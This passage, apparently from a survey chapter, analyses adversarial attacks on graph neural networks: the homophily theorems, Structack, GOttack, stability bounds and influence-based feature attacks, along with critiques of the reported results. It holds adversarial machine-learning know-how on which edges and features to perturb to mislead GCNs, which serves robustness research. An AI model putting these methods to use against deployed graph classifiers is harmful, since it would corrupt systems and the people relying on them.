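On Cora-ML, almost all nodes that Zügner and Günnemann could certify for 50 or more changes had a purity of at least 80%, measured with the classes that the GCN predicted, not the true ones. This makes sense because a few altered words have little effect when many neighbours support the same class.

However, the finding that very robust nodes are nearly always pure does not imply that pure nodes are nearly always robust. Most nodes in a homophilous network have fairly high purity, so some of the pattern would appear even if purity had no effect. Because purity is measured using predicted classes, strong features could also produce both high purity and high robustness. Neighbouring nodes share much of their neighbourhoods, so features that give one node a large margin also tend to give its neighbours the same predicted class.

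Nodes of medium degree seemed to be the most robust, whereas nodes with more neighbours tend to be safer against added edges. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that each neighbour has a large influence on a low-degree node, while a high-degree node gives the attacker many places to make changes.

That second reason applies much less to added edges. An attacker who changes features can only use nodes already near the target, so each extra neighbour provides more words to alter and makes the limit per node matter less. An attacker who adds edges can choose from nearly the whole graph, whatever the target's degree. Extra neighbours then reduce the weight of each added node without giving the attacker many more options. The plot of robustness against degree does not rule out that high-degree nodes also have more mixed neighbourhoods.

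Degree also affects how much an attacker would change each node's features to disturb the whole graph. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) solves this problem for a GCN without the ReLU, with a limit on the total squared size of the changes. The scores shift most when the change to each node $u$ is proportional to $\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_u|}$, so a node with 15 neighbours gets twice as large a change as a node with three.

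High-degree nodes are not necessarily the easiest to mislead. Under this attack, each node's scores shift in proportion to the square root of the size of its closed neighbourhood. But where neighbours agree, the original margin grows at roughly the same rate, so the two effects about cancel. The result of Mafi and colleagues mainly concerns where to place the changes.

### When an attack must lower homophily

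If mixed neighbours shrink the margin, an attacker should benefit from making a neighbourhood more mixed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, prove a version of this for evasion attacks that change one edge. Their theorem covers graphs with $h\ge 1/C$, where $h$ is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class and $C$ is the number of classes. The threshold $1/C$ is the share expected if edges formed at random between classes of equal size. On such graphs, the only changes that lower the target's margin reduce homophily, either by adding an edge to a node of another class or by removing an edge to a node of its own class.

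The condition is easy to meet. Cora has seven classes, so the threshold $1/C$ is 0.14, while its homophily is 0.80. Citeseer and PubMed also exceed their thresholds by a wide margin.

The proof uses a two-layer network that has no ReLU and takes plain averages over closed neighbourhoods. Zhu and colleagues assume that every node's features indicate its class equally strongly, and that every node has the same share $h$ of neighbours from its own class, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. They call the node at the other end of the changed edge the gambit node, and assume that the network classifies it correctly.

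When the attacker joins a gambit node to the target, it influences the target in two ways. The target's second layer includes the gambit node's first-layer average, which combines the gambit node with its own neighbours. The gambit node's features also enter the target's first-layer average, which the target uses again through its self-loop. Rearranging their proof, the push towards the gambit node's class has the same sign as

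$$\frac{1+d_a s}{d_a+1}+\frac{1}{d+1},\qquad s=h-\frac{1-h}{C-1}$$

Here $d$ is the degree of the target and $d_a$ is the degree of the gambit node. $s$ is the share of a node's neighbours in its own class minus the share in any one other class. It is zero or positive exactly when $h\ge 1/C$, and then the whole sum is positive at any degree. In that case, a new neighbour always pushes the target towards the neighbour's own class, so it can lower the margin only if its class differs from the target's.

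A change that lowers homophily can still fail, because the theorem concerns whether the margin falls, and a small fall may not change the prediction. The proof also leaves out how the old weights shrink when the target gains a neighbour. In the earlier example with two neighbours, that shrinking caused about a third of the damage from the first added edge.

The theorem's most important assumption is probably that all nodes in a class have identical features. In real data, a paper on the target's topic may contain unusual words that suggest another topic, and linking the target to it could lower the margin while raising homophily. The theorem therefore describes a strong tendency in real networks, with some exceptions.

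To test it, Zhu and colleagues let Nettack change one edge at each of 180 randomly selected targets per dataset, in three sets of 60. They examined the effective attacks on nodes that the GCN had classified correctly. Of the 150 such attacks on Cora, 149 added an edge and one removed an edge. All effective attacks on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed lowered homophily as measured by the true classes. The agreement is impressive, but Nettack's surrogate is close to the model in the proof, so an attack planned on a different model would be a harder test.

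### What changes on heterophilous graphs

When $h$ is below $1/C$, $s$ is negative because a node's neighbours, on balance, point away from its class. If the gambit node has few neighbours, its own features outweigh theirs, and attacks still work by lowering homophily. If it has many neighbours, its first-layer average may point away from its own class. Connecting it to a target of the same class can then lower the target's margin, and such an attack raises homophily.

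For this reversal, Zhu and colleagues require a target degree above $C-2$ and a gambit degree of at least

$$\frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}$$

With five classes and a target of degree 10, that means at least seven neighbours, which is enough only if no edges join nodes of the same class. The required degrees increase with $h$, and the reversal becomes impossible when $h$ reaches $1/C$.

The strongly heterophilous dataset is a sample from Snap Patents, a patent network with five classes and $h=0.134$. With these values, the formula rules out a reversal at any target with fewer than 12 neighbours. A target with 20 neighbours would need a gambit node with more than 30. The mean degree in the sample is 5.3, so few pairs of nodes can meet the conditions.

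Nettack didn't use such pairs. Almost all its gambit nodes on the heterophilous graphs had one or two neighbours, and none had more than five. So the experiments support the low-degree part of the theory but don't test the reversal.

It also matters whether one uses true or predicted classes. On Snap Patents, only 65% of the effective attacks joined nodes with different true classes, but all of them joined nodes with different predicted classes. In the other 35%, Nettack used a gambit node from the target's true class that the GCN misclassified. The GCN adds up the features of a node and its neighbours, and for these gambit nodes they indicated a different class.

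The link between the class mix around a node and its margin can also reverse. In the formula from Loveland and colleagues, the denominator is negative when $h$ is low and $d$ is large enough. With $d=6$ and $h=0.1$, a node with no neighbours of its own class has a margin of 1.32, and a node with six has −1.84. The network was trained on a graph where most neighbours belong to the other class, so it misclassifies a node whose neighbours all share its class. Loveland and colleagues also report from five real-world datasets that networks can fail on nodes whose local class mix differs from the graph's overall mix. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes a study that similarly attributes the weakness of GCNs on heterophilous graphs to structure unlike that seen in training.

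Between strong homophily and strong heterophily, a node's neighbours are weak evidence of its class, so having many of them may not protect it. FB100, a Facebook network that Zhu and colleagues also tested, has two classes, a mean degree of about 77 and $h=0.53$. If a node has 40 neighbours of its own class and 37 of the other, its own class has a majority of only three. In a poisoning attack with a budget equal to each target's degree, Nettack cut GCN accuracy on the targets from 56% to 0% on FB100 and from 83% to 18% on Cora. But 56% is close to chance for two classes, so many of the correct predictions on FB100 may have been lucky and easy to overturn.

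On a heterophilous graph, a mixed neighbourhood is not a sign of tampering either. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard, a defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes, deleted nearly every edge of the Chameleon network. The attacks misled none of the targets as their budget grew, but only because so little of the graph was left.

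## Which added edge does the most damage

The worked examples varied the target but gave all the attacker's nodes a closed neighbourhood of three. In a real graph, the nodes an attacker can choose from may have one neighbour or hundreds, lie near the target or far from it, and have very different features. The damage from one added edge can therefore vary widely, even for the same target.

### The degree of the added node

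In the one-layer example, an added node $x$ reaches the target $v$ with weight $1/\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_x|\,|\mathcal{N}_v|}$, which falls as $x$ gets more neighbours of its own. If every added node has a closed neighbourhood of size $c$, the total at a target with $d$ neighbours turns negative when

$$k>\sqrt{c}\left(\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of added edges and $m=d+1+k$, as before. The number of edges the attacker needs grows roughly with $\sqrt{c}$.

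| Closed neighbourhood of each added node | Weight of the first one at a target with 2 neighbours | Edges needed, 2 neighbours | Edges needed, 12 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 3 | 11 |
| 11 | 0.15 | 5 | 21 |
| 101 | 0.05 | 13 | 62 |

An attacker who uses only hubs with 100 neighbours needs 13 edges instead of three to mislead the smaller target. The first hub's edge lowers the total from 0.91 to 0.70, and 0.16 of that 0.21 drop comes from the old weights shrinking rather than from the hub's features. A single hub would need a value of about −15 to mislead this target, compared with −2.6 for a node with a closed neighbourhood of three.

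In a two-layer network without the ReLU, the added node's own features reach the target with weight 0.17 if $c=3$ and 0.013 if $c=101$, a wider gap than in one layer. But the second layer also brings in the features of the added node's other neighbours, and the hub has 99 of them. If each has a closed neighbourhood of four, its weight is only 1/404, but together they have a weight of 0.245. The low-degree node has only one other neighbour, and the target's own +1, which comes back through the new edge with the same weight, cancels that neighbour's contribution.

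If every node on the attacker's side has a feature value of −1, the hub contributes −0.26 in total and the low-degree node −0.17, so the hub is now the better choice. If the features of the hub's neighbours cancelled out, the hub would contribute only about −0.01.

Zhu and colleagues' formula for a network that takes plain averages also suggests that the added node's degree matters little when its neighbours share its label. With Cora's homophily of 0.80 and a target with two neighbours, raising the added node's degree from 2 to 100 reduces its effect on the target by less than a tenth.

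Even so, Nettack mostly chose nodes with one or two neighbours on the heterophilous graphs, where a node's neighbours tend to counteract its own features. On homophilous graphs, a likely reason to prefer low-degree nodes is that an average over two or three nodes is more likely to be extreme than an average over a hundred, and the attacker needs only one extreme node. The preference also depends on the model under attack. Attacks designed against a defence that uses a low-rank approximation of the graph add edges to high-degree nodes instead.

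### Structack: choosing edges without seeing features

*Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that adds edges between low-degree nodes that are far apart. The attacker sees only the graph's edges, not the features, labels or model. This is a poisoning attack that aims to lower the overall accuracy of a GCN trained on the altered graph, with no particular target node.

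Their argument about degree uses a GCN without the ReLU. If $u$ and $w$ are neighbours and the network has $K$ layers, the weight with which the features of $w$ reach $u$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_u|\,|\mathcal{N}_w|}}\sum_{\text{walks}}\;\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_{v_i}|}$$

The sum runs over all walks of $K$ steps between the two nodes, including steps along self-loops, and $v_1,\dots,v_{K-1}$ are the nodes in between. For two layers, this is the formula for $[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}$ given earlier. The factor in front shrinks as either degree grows, so Hussain and colleagues conclude that high-degree nodes have less impact on their neighbours. However, the derivation covers only the features of $w$ itself and leaves out those it passes on from its own neighbours, which made the hub effective in the two-layer example.

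The distance between two nodes matters because it suggests whether they belong to the same class. It doesn't affect the weight of the new edge, since the nodes become neighbours once the attacker joins them. Many networks consist of communities, groups of nodes with many edges inside the group and few leading out. Nodes in the same community tend to have the same class and similar features, and the paths between them tend to be short. A distant node is therefore likely to belong to another community, and so to another class. An attacker who can't see the classes can use distance in their place, although this should work less well on heterophilous graphs.

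Hussain and colleagues tested both ideas on five graphs by adding 5% more edges, then training a GCN. To test degree, they sorted the nodes into ten groups by degree and added edges between random members of each pair of groups. Accuracy was lowest when the new edges joined two low-degree nodes. To test distance, they picked random nodes and joined them to nodes from the nearest tenth of the graph, then the next tenth, and so on. Edges to more distant nodes lowered accuracy more.

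The degree experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the added neighbour's degree, because in an attack on overall accuracy, an added edge can cause either of its nodes to be misclassified. Edges between low-degree nodes would be effective even if the added neighbour's degree made no difference, because low-degree nodes are easier to cause to be misclassified. A cleaner test would keep the target nodes fixed and vary only the nodes connected to them.

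#### Selection and pairing

With a budget of $k$ edges, Structack has two steps.

1. It selects the $2k$ nodes with the lowest centrality, which in the simplest version means the lowest degree. It puts the $k$ lowest in one set and the other $k$ in a second set.
2. It pairs each node in the first set with one in the second so that the total similarity of the pairs is as low as possible, and adds an edge between the two nodes in each pair. In the simplest version, low similarity means a long distance.

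Joining the most distant pair first can miss the largest total distance. Suppose $a$ is 2 steps from $c$ and 8 from $d$, while $b$ is 7 steps from $c$ and 9 from $d$. Joining $b$ to $d$ first leaves $a$ with $c$, for a total of 11, whereas the other pairing gives 15. Structack finds the pairing with the largest total using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching problems.

Other versions measure centrality by PageRank (roughly, how often a random walk visits a node) or measure similarity by the density of edges between two nodes' communities. Across 24 combinations, how the nodes were chosen mattered more than how they were paired. Choosing nodes by degree or PageRank and pairing them at random beat half of the other combinations.

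#### Results against gradient-based attacks

The table compares GCN accuracy after the degree-and-distance version and after two attacks that also use the features and some of the labels. Each attack can change up to 5% of the edges. Metattack uses gradients to find edge changes that reduce a surrogate model's accuracy after training. PGD (projected gradient descent) searches with fractional edges, as MiBTack does, and also needs the attacked model's parameters.

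| | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.9% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Random added edges | 72.6% | 80.6% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Structack | 71.7% | 78.8% | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| Metattack | 69.2% | 76.8% | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| PGD | 63.8% | 75.2% | 80.2% | 83.3% |

Hussain and colleagues describe Structack as comparable with the best attacks on most datasets. This holds for Cora-ML and Polblogs, but on Citeseer Structack had almost no effect, while PGD lowered the GCN's accuracy by eight points. On Cora, random edges lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and Structack lowered it by 4.6, so choosing low-degree, distant nodes added less than two points. The Polblogs result may overstate how well Structack compares with better-informed attacks, because the blogs have no features and those attacks have less extra information to exploit.

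Structack's clearest advantage is speed. On PubMed, the degree-and-distance version took eight minutes and PGD took about 26 hours, while Metattack hadn't finished after three weeks.

Structack is also easier to detect than PGD. With a budget of 5% of the edges on Cora, it adds an edge to each of the 506 nodes with the fewest neighbours, a fifth of the graph, which visibly distorts the degree distribution. Hussain and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the degrees and clustering of the original and altered graphs. The largest budget they tried on Cora that passed the test was 0.75% for Structack and 7.5% for PGD. The accuracy results above therefore come from a budget at which Structack would fail the test.

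### Bounds on how far the output can move

Another way to compare edges is to ask how much they can change the GCN's aggregation step, whatever the features are. Let $\hat{A}'$ be the matrix of aggregation weights after the attack. The error matrix is

$$E=\hat{A}'-\hat{A}$$

The entry $E_{uv}$ is the new weight of the edge between $u$ and $v$ if that edge was added, the negative of its old weight if it was deleted, and the change in its weight if it stayed. The size of $E$, written $\|E\|_2$, is the largest factor by which $E$ can stretch a vector that assigns one number to each node. It is at most 2 because $\hat{A}$ and $\hat{A}'$ both have size 1.

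*On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2020) bounds $\|E\|_2$ by the largest absolute row sum of $E$. Each row belongs to one node, so the bound depends on the worst-affected node. The paper applies this bound to rewiring, where the attacker deletes two edges and reconnects their four ends differently, so that every node keeps its degree. The remaining edges therefore keep their weights, and only deleted and added edges appear in $E$.

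In *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2021), the bound for a graph without self-loops is

$$\|E\|_2\le\max_u\frac{2r_u}{\sqrt{d_u\,\delta_u}}$$

Here $r_u$ is the number of rewirings that involve node $u$, $d_u$ is its degree and $\delta_u$ is the smallest degree among the relevant neighbours. The 2 appears because each rewiring removes one edge from $u$ and adds another. A GCN has self-loops, so both degrees increase by 1.

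If one rewiring replaces a neighbour of a degree-two node, and the old and new neighbours also have degree two, the node's term is $2/\sqrt{2\cdot 2}=1$. If all three degrees are 50, the term is $2/\sqrt{50\cdot 50}=0.04$. With self-loops, the two values are 0.67 and 0.04. Ten rewirings at the same degree-50 node raise its term to 0.4, but ten spread over different nodes leave the maximum at 0.04. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the changed edges join high-degree nodes and are not concentrated around any one node.

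The two papers define $\delta_u$ over different neighbours. In the first, it covers only the nodes that $u$ loses or gains. In the second, it covers all of $u$'s original neighbours, and Kenlay and colleagues assume that rewiring leaves the smallest degree unchanged. The bound can fail when this assumption does. Suppose one edge joins two nodes of degree 10 whose neighbours all have degree 10 or more, and another joins a hub of degree 100 to a node of degree 1. The attacker rewires these edges so that the degree-1 node is attached to one of the degree-10 nodes. The second paper's formula gives 0.2 for all four nodes, but the new edge has a weight of $1/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.32$, and $\|E\|_2$ can't be smaller than any entry of $E$. The first paper's definition avoids this problem.

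#### Adding edges without removing any

Most attacks simply add edges, which changes the weights of the old ones too. Kenlay and colleagues cover this case with a longer bound:

$$\|E\|_2\le\max_u\left[\frac{q_u}{\sqrt{d'_u\,\delta'_u}}+\frac{p_u+\beta_u\,(d_u-p_u)}{\sqrt{d_u\,\delta_u}}\right],\qquad \beta_u=\frac{\alpha_u}{1-\alpha_u}$$

The attacker adds $q_u$ edges at $u$ and deletes $p_u$. A prime marks values after the attack, and $\delta_u$ is the smallest degree among all of $u$'s neighbours. The part with $\beta_u$ covers the $d_u-p_u$ edges that stay and depends on $\alpha_u$, the largest relative change in degree at $u$ or any of its neighbours.

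When the attacker joins two nodes that each have two neighbours, all of degree two, the bound is 1.41 but the exact row sum is only 0.52. For nodes and neighbours of degree 50, the bound is 0.04 and the exact value is 0.03. So the bound is loosest where the nodes are most vulnerable. It also requires $\alpha_u<1$, so it doesn't apply to adding an edge to a node with only one neighbour, the easiest kind of target.

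A large upper bound doesn't prove that an edge is harmful, but Kenlay and colleagues also give a lower bound, using the fact that $\|E\|_2$ is at least as large as the largest entry of $E$. The error is at least 1/3 if both ends of a new edge have closed neighbourhoods of three nodes after the attack, but the lower bound is only about 0.02 if they have closed neighbourhoods of 51.

In the later paper, Kenlay and colleagues tested these ideas on random graphs with 100 nodes, using a fixed filter that removes noise from a signal. They changed 10% of the edges in several ways. PGD produced the largest errors, and on graphs with a few large hubs it tended to change edges at low-degree nodes. A search for the least harmful changes picked edges at the hubs. On graphs where every node had three neighbours, so degree could not affect the choice, PGD tended to place its new edges next to each other.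 Both patterns agree with the bound, but the experiment measured changes in the filter's output, not misclassifications by a trained classifier.

#### What the bounds leave open about a single node

To bound the change in a trained GCN's scores, Kenlay and colleagues multiply $\|E\|_2$ by the number of layers, the sizes of the trained weight matrices and the square root of the number of features. For a two-layer GCN on Cora, which has 1,433 features, that factor is about 76 before the weight matrices are included. They expect the bound to be loose. It also covers the combined change in the scores of all nodes, so even when it is small, the change may be spread across the graph or fall mostly on one node, whose margin may be smaller than the bound.

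The bounds also ignore which class a new edge pushes the prediction towards. Suppose a target could gain one of two neighbours with the same degree, one from its own class and one from another. Either edge would have the same weight and shrink the old weights equally, so the target's row sum would be the same. But the edge to the same class would probably support the correct prediction, while the other would work against it. The attacker needs the features to tell the two edges apart.

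### Neighbours with dissimilar features

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, examined the features of the nodes that attacks connect to their targets. They measured the similarity of two papers by the Jaccard index, which is the number of words that occur in both divided by the number that occur in at least one. If two papers have 18 words each and share four, their Jaccard index is 4/32, or 0.125.

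One experiment on Cora-ML used the gradient of a GCN's loss to attack nodes that the GCN classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. After the attack, many more of the targets' neighbours had a low similarity to them. Nettack showed the same pattern at a target with three neighbours. It removed the edge to a paper whose Jaccard index with the target was 0.113, and added edges to two papers that had no words in common with the target. Nettack could also change words, but it changed only edges.

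Wu and colleagues attribute the damage such edges do to the way a GCN aggregates features. Changing one word alters a single entry of a feature vector, and a node's other neighbours can easily mask that change. Adding an edge brings in the new neighbour's whole vector, which can shift every entry.

The low similarity is weaker evidence of deliberate choice than it looks, because most pairs of papers share few words. If two papers each contained 20 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,433, they would have no words in common about three quarters of the time. Real papers use some words much more than others, so the actual proportion is probably lower, but an attacker who picked partners at random would still add many dissimilar neighbours. Measuring how much the attack increases dissimilarity would require comparing the histograms with those for random edges.

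Wu and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which the GCN learned a weight for every edge while training on a graph that Nettack had altered. The GCN had misclassified the target with a confidence of 0.998, but with learned weights it classified the target correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Most of the edges with zero similarity got low weights, and all of those edges came from the attack. This was only one target, but deleting zero-similarity edges before training also restored most of the correct predictions in a larger test.

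An added edge hurts the target when it connects the target to a paper that gives strong evidence for one particular wrong class. Such papers usually share few words with the target, but dissimilarity alone doesn't make an edge damaging, because a paper can share no words with the target and still give only weak evidence for any topic.

### GOttack: nodes at the edge of the graph

*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes the added node by its position in small subgraphs called graphlets. Each graphlet here consists of up to five connected nodes and all the edges between them. A set of interchangeable positions in a graphlet, such as the two ends of a path, is called an orbit, and these graphlets have 73 orbits in total.

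Two orbits matter most for the attack. Orbit 15 is either end of a five-node path. Orbit 18 is one end of a three-node path whose other end has two more nodes attached. GOttack counts how often each node occupies each orbit and labels the node with its two most frequent orbits. Nodes labeled 1518 tend to lie on the periphery of the graph.

The table shows how many nodes have this label and how often Nettack chose one for its first and second edge changes.

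| | Share of all nodes | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Citeseer | 22.0% | 51.6% | 61.3% |
| Polblogs | 9.4% | 97.5% | 60.0% |
| PubMed | 20.1% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

Alom and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks mostly use 1518 nodes. This holds for Nettack on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs, but not on the other two datasets. On PubMed, Nettack's first changes used these nodes only slightly more often than chance, and its second changes used them less often.

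The explanation for GOttack resembles the one for Structack. A random walk takes a long time to reach a peripheral node, so such a node is probably far from the target and in a different class. The measurements support this only slightly. GOttack's edges shortened the average distance from the target to nodes of other classes by 0.03 steps, and to nodes of its own class by 0.02.

Low degree may explain at least part of the pattern. A node with one neighbour cannot be in the middle of a path, so all its orbits are end positions. The 1518 group probably contains many such nodes. An attack restricted to low-degree nodes, whatever their orbits, would show how much the orbits add beyond degree.

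#### What the restriction gains

GOttack scores edge changes on a surrogate much as Nettack does, but it considers only nodes in the 1518 group, about 23% of all nodes, as partners for the target. It took 9% to 44% less time than Nettack on four datasets but saved no time on PubMed. The abstract says that GOttack takes about 55% of the time of the fastest competitor, but that figure comes from a comparison with Nettack on BlogCatalog, where three other attacks were faster than both.

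GOttack's advantage in success rate over other attacks is doubtful. With a budget of one edge, Alom and colleagues report overall misclassification rates of 52.1% for GOttack and 47.0% for Nettack, which are medians across 15 combinations of dataset and model. The means are closer, at 45.9% and 44.8%, and another attack, SGA, has a higher mean of 46.3%.

A smaller search is also unlikely to find better edges. With one edge to change, the best 1518 node can't beat the best node overall on the same surrogate. Any advantage over Nettack would have to come from edges that transfer better to the attacked model, or from the limits Nettack's rule against distorting the degree distribution places on its choices.

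A later benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, who include all four GOttack authors, tuned the models and chose targets with a wider range of degrees. In one-edge evasion attacks on a GCN, GOttack made the model misclassify 28.5% of targets on Cora, 25.6% on Citeseer and 35.9% on PubMed, compared with 29.6%, 28.1% and 33.7% for Nettack. Restricting the search to peripheral nodes therefore seems to weaken the attack little on homophilous graphs, but it doesn't seem to strengthen it either.

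On the heterophilous Squirrel and Chameleon networks, GOttack misled 13% and 23% of targets, while a simpler gradient attack called FGA misled 62% on each. Nettack misled only 2% and 3%, so GOttack's restriction to peripheral nodes can't be the main reason for its poor results.

Ngo and colleagues also tried an attack that chooses the other end of each edge using only degree and features, without gradients or a surrogate model. With one edge, it succeeded on only 11% to 15% of targets on the three citation networks, less than two thirds the rate of any other attack they tested. But against defended models on the same networks, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings. The other attacks chose their edges using undefended surrogates, which may help much less once a defence changes how the model uses a node's neighbours.

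## Nodes whose disturbance spreads furthest

A node that is hard to attack can still be useful for attacking others. A much-cited paper, for example, tends to be a hard target, but its words are included in the sums for every paper it is linked to, so an attacker who can edit those words affects all of those papers at once.

The square roots in the GCN's normalisation limit this reach. Suppose an attacker adds 1 to the feature of a paper in a one-layer network where every neighbour has a closed neighbourhood of four nodes. If the paper has three neighbours, it and its neighbours each shift by 1/4, for a total of 1. If it has 63 neighbours, each neighbour shifts by 1/16 and the paper itself by 1/64, for a total of 3.95. The total grows roughly with the square root of the degree, while the shift at any single neighbour shrinks. With plain averages instead, each of the 63 neighbours would still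 shift by 1/4, and the total would be 15.8.

### Influence as a random walk

Over several layers, one can describe influence with a random walk. The walk starts at some node $j$ and at each step moves to a node chosen at random from the closed neighbourhood of its current position, so it sometimes stays where it is. Let $M$ be the matrix with $M_{ji}=1/|\mathcal{N}_j|$ when $i$ is in the closed neighbourhood of $j$, and zero otherwise. Then $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a walk from $j$ is at $i$ after $L$ steps. It is also the weight with which the features of $i$ reach the output of $j$ in an $L$-layer network that takes plain averages and has no ReLU. For the standard GCN weights,

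$$[\hat{A}^L]_{ji}=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{N}_j|}{|\mathcal{N}_i|}}\;[M^L]_{ji}$$

The walk starts at the node whose prediction changes and ends at the node whose features the attacker edits, so it runs in the opposite direction to the features.

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, turn this into an importance score for each node:

$$I_i=\sum_j [M^L]_{ji}$$

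If one walk starts at every node, $I_i$ is the expected number of walks that end at $i$. In a star with one hub and four leaves, the hub has a score of 1.84 after two steps and each leaf has 0.79. As the number of steps grows on a connected graph, the score approaches a value proportional to $|\mathcal{N}_i|$, which here is 1.92 for the hub and 0.77 for each leaf. Scores from long walks therefore rank nodes by degree, while scores from short walks also depend on how the neighbours are connected. A neighbour with few other edges adds more to the score of $i$, because a walk that starts there has fewer nodes to move to and is more likely to step to $i$.

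Ma and colleagues show that if an attacker adds a fixed small vector to the features of node $i$, the expected change in the total loss is approximately proportional to $I_i$, with the same constant for every node. An attacker can therefore rank nodes by $I_i$ without knowing the trained matrices or any prediction. The result relies on plain averages, a small change, labels that follow the same distribution at every node and a technical assumption about the network.

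### Why the highest scores are not the best choice

The changes in loss add up across attacked nodes, so attacking the highest-scoring nodes raises the loss most. Misclassifications don't add up in the same way. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a workshop version of the paper, explains that pushing an already misclassified node further towards the wrong class doesn't add to the number of errors.

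Suppose editing node $a$ makes the network misclassify papers 1 to 10, editing $b$ does the same for papers 1 to 9, and editing $c$ for papers 11 to 15. An attacker who picks the two nodes with the widest reach, $a$ and $b$, causes ten papers to be misclassified, whereas picking $a$ and $c$ would affect 15.

When Ma and colleagues attacked a GCN trained on Citeseer, the loss rose almost linearly as they made the feature change larger, but accuracy soon stopped falling. They also proved that the misclassification rate is close to a submodular function, one whose value rises no more when a node is added to a set than when the same node is added to a smaller set inside it. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the node that raises the value most, is guaranteed to reach a fixed fraction of the best possible value for such functions.

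The proof needs a strong assumption. If the attacker edits up to $r$ nodes, more than $r/(r+1)$ of the nodes that the edits mislead together must be nodes that one of the edits would mislead on its own. On Cora, where $r$ is 27, that share is more than 96%. It is safer to treat the method that follows as a sensible heuristic than to assume it has a guarantee.

1. For each node $j$, find the 30 nodes with the largest values in its row of $M^4$, and record that they cover $j$.
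2. Among the nodes the attacker may edit, choose the one that covers the most nodes.
3. Remove the nodes it covers from the count, on the assumption that they are now misclassified. Rule out its direct neighbours as further choices, because they probably influence much the same nodes.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

In the experiments, the attacker edited 1% of the nodes after training. It could not edit the 10% with the highest degrees, which represent celebrity accounts on a social network. The table shows accuracy for two-layer GCNs and for one seven-layer jumping knowledge network (JK-Net), which combines the outputs of its layers.

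| Nodes edited | Cora, GCN | Citeseer, GCN | PubMed, GCN | Cora, JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 75.1% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| Random | 81.3% | 71.3% | 82.0% | 68.8% |
| Highest degree | 78.2% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 60.7% |
| Highest score | 79.5% | 69.9% | 79.8% | 71.2% |
| Corrected score | 78.5% | 65.1% | 77.3% | 52.7% |

The correction helps a lot on the JK-Net, where attacking nodes chosen by the uncorrected score does less damage than attacking nodes chosen at random. This model also has the largest drop in the study, 33.5 points. The largest drop on a GCN is 10.0 points, perhaps because a change spreads at most two steps instead of seven.

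Choosing the permitted nodes with the most neighbours works about as well as the corrected score for the GCN on Cora, and better than the uncorrected score in all four columns. Degree counts how many nodes an edit reaches, whereas the uncorrected score adds up how strongly the edit affects them. If a small effect is enough to get most nodes misclassified, the number of nodes reached should matter more than the total effect, which would also explain why the correction helps.

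Ma and colleagues changed 2% of the features. The attack was not fully blind, because they used the attacked model's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to choose which features to change and in which direction. They argue that a real attacker would know this from experience with the subject. The gradients affect the size of the drops but not the choice of nodes, so the comparison between rows is fair.

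### The separation principle

As noted earlier, Mafi and colleagues found that the feature changes that shift a GCN's scores most are proportional to $\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_u|}$ at each node $u$. Their full result also gives the features to change. If $\Delta X$ is the change to the features and $W$ is the product of the trained matrices, the scores change by $\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W$. The attacker maximises $\|\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W\|_2$ while keeping the sum of squared feature changes within $\gamma$. The solution is

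$$\Delta X^{*}=\sqrt{\gamma}\;q\,w_1^{\top},\qquad q_u=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{N}_u|}{\sum_k|\mathcal{N}_k|}}$$

The vector $q$ depends only on the graph and determines how much each node changes. The vector $w_1$, the direction in feature space that $W$ stretches most, depends only on the trained weights and determines which features change. Mafi and colleagues call this the separation principle, because one can compute the two vectors independently and multiply them.

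The proof splits $\Delta X$ into components along the eigenvectors of $\hat{A}$, which are the vectors that $\hat{A}$ rescales without turning. Each layer multiplies each component by its eigenvalue. No eigenvalue of $\hat{A}$ is larger than 1 in absolute value, so spreading the budget over several components can't beat putting all of it on one whose eigenvalue is 1. The vector $q$ is that eigenvector. For the node $v$, leaving out the common denominator,

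$$\sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}_v}\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_u|}}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_u|\,|\mathcal{N}_v|}}=\frac{|\mathcal{N}_v|}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_v|}}=\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_v|}$$

So $\hat{A}q=q$, and the best allocation is the same for any number of layers. The same argument on the feature side selects $w_1$.

#### Allocating a budget on a five-node star

In the star with one hub and four leaves, the closed neighbourhoods have sizes 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which add up to 13. As multiples of $\sqrt{\gamma}$, the hub's feature change has size $\sqrt{5/13}=0.62$ and each leaf's has size $\sqrt{2/13}=0.39$. In squared terms, the hub gets 38% of the budget and each leaf gets 15%. These are also the shares of time a long random walk spends at each node.

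The next table compares this with other ways to spend the same budget in a two-layer network, always using $w_1$ as the feature direction.

| Allocation | Output change, relative to the best |
|---|---|
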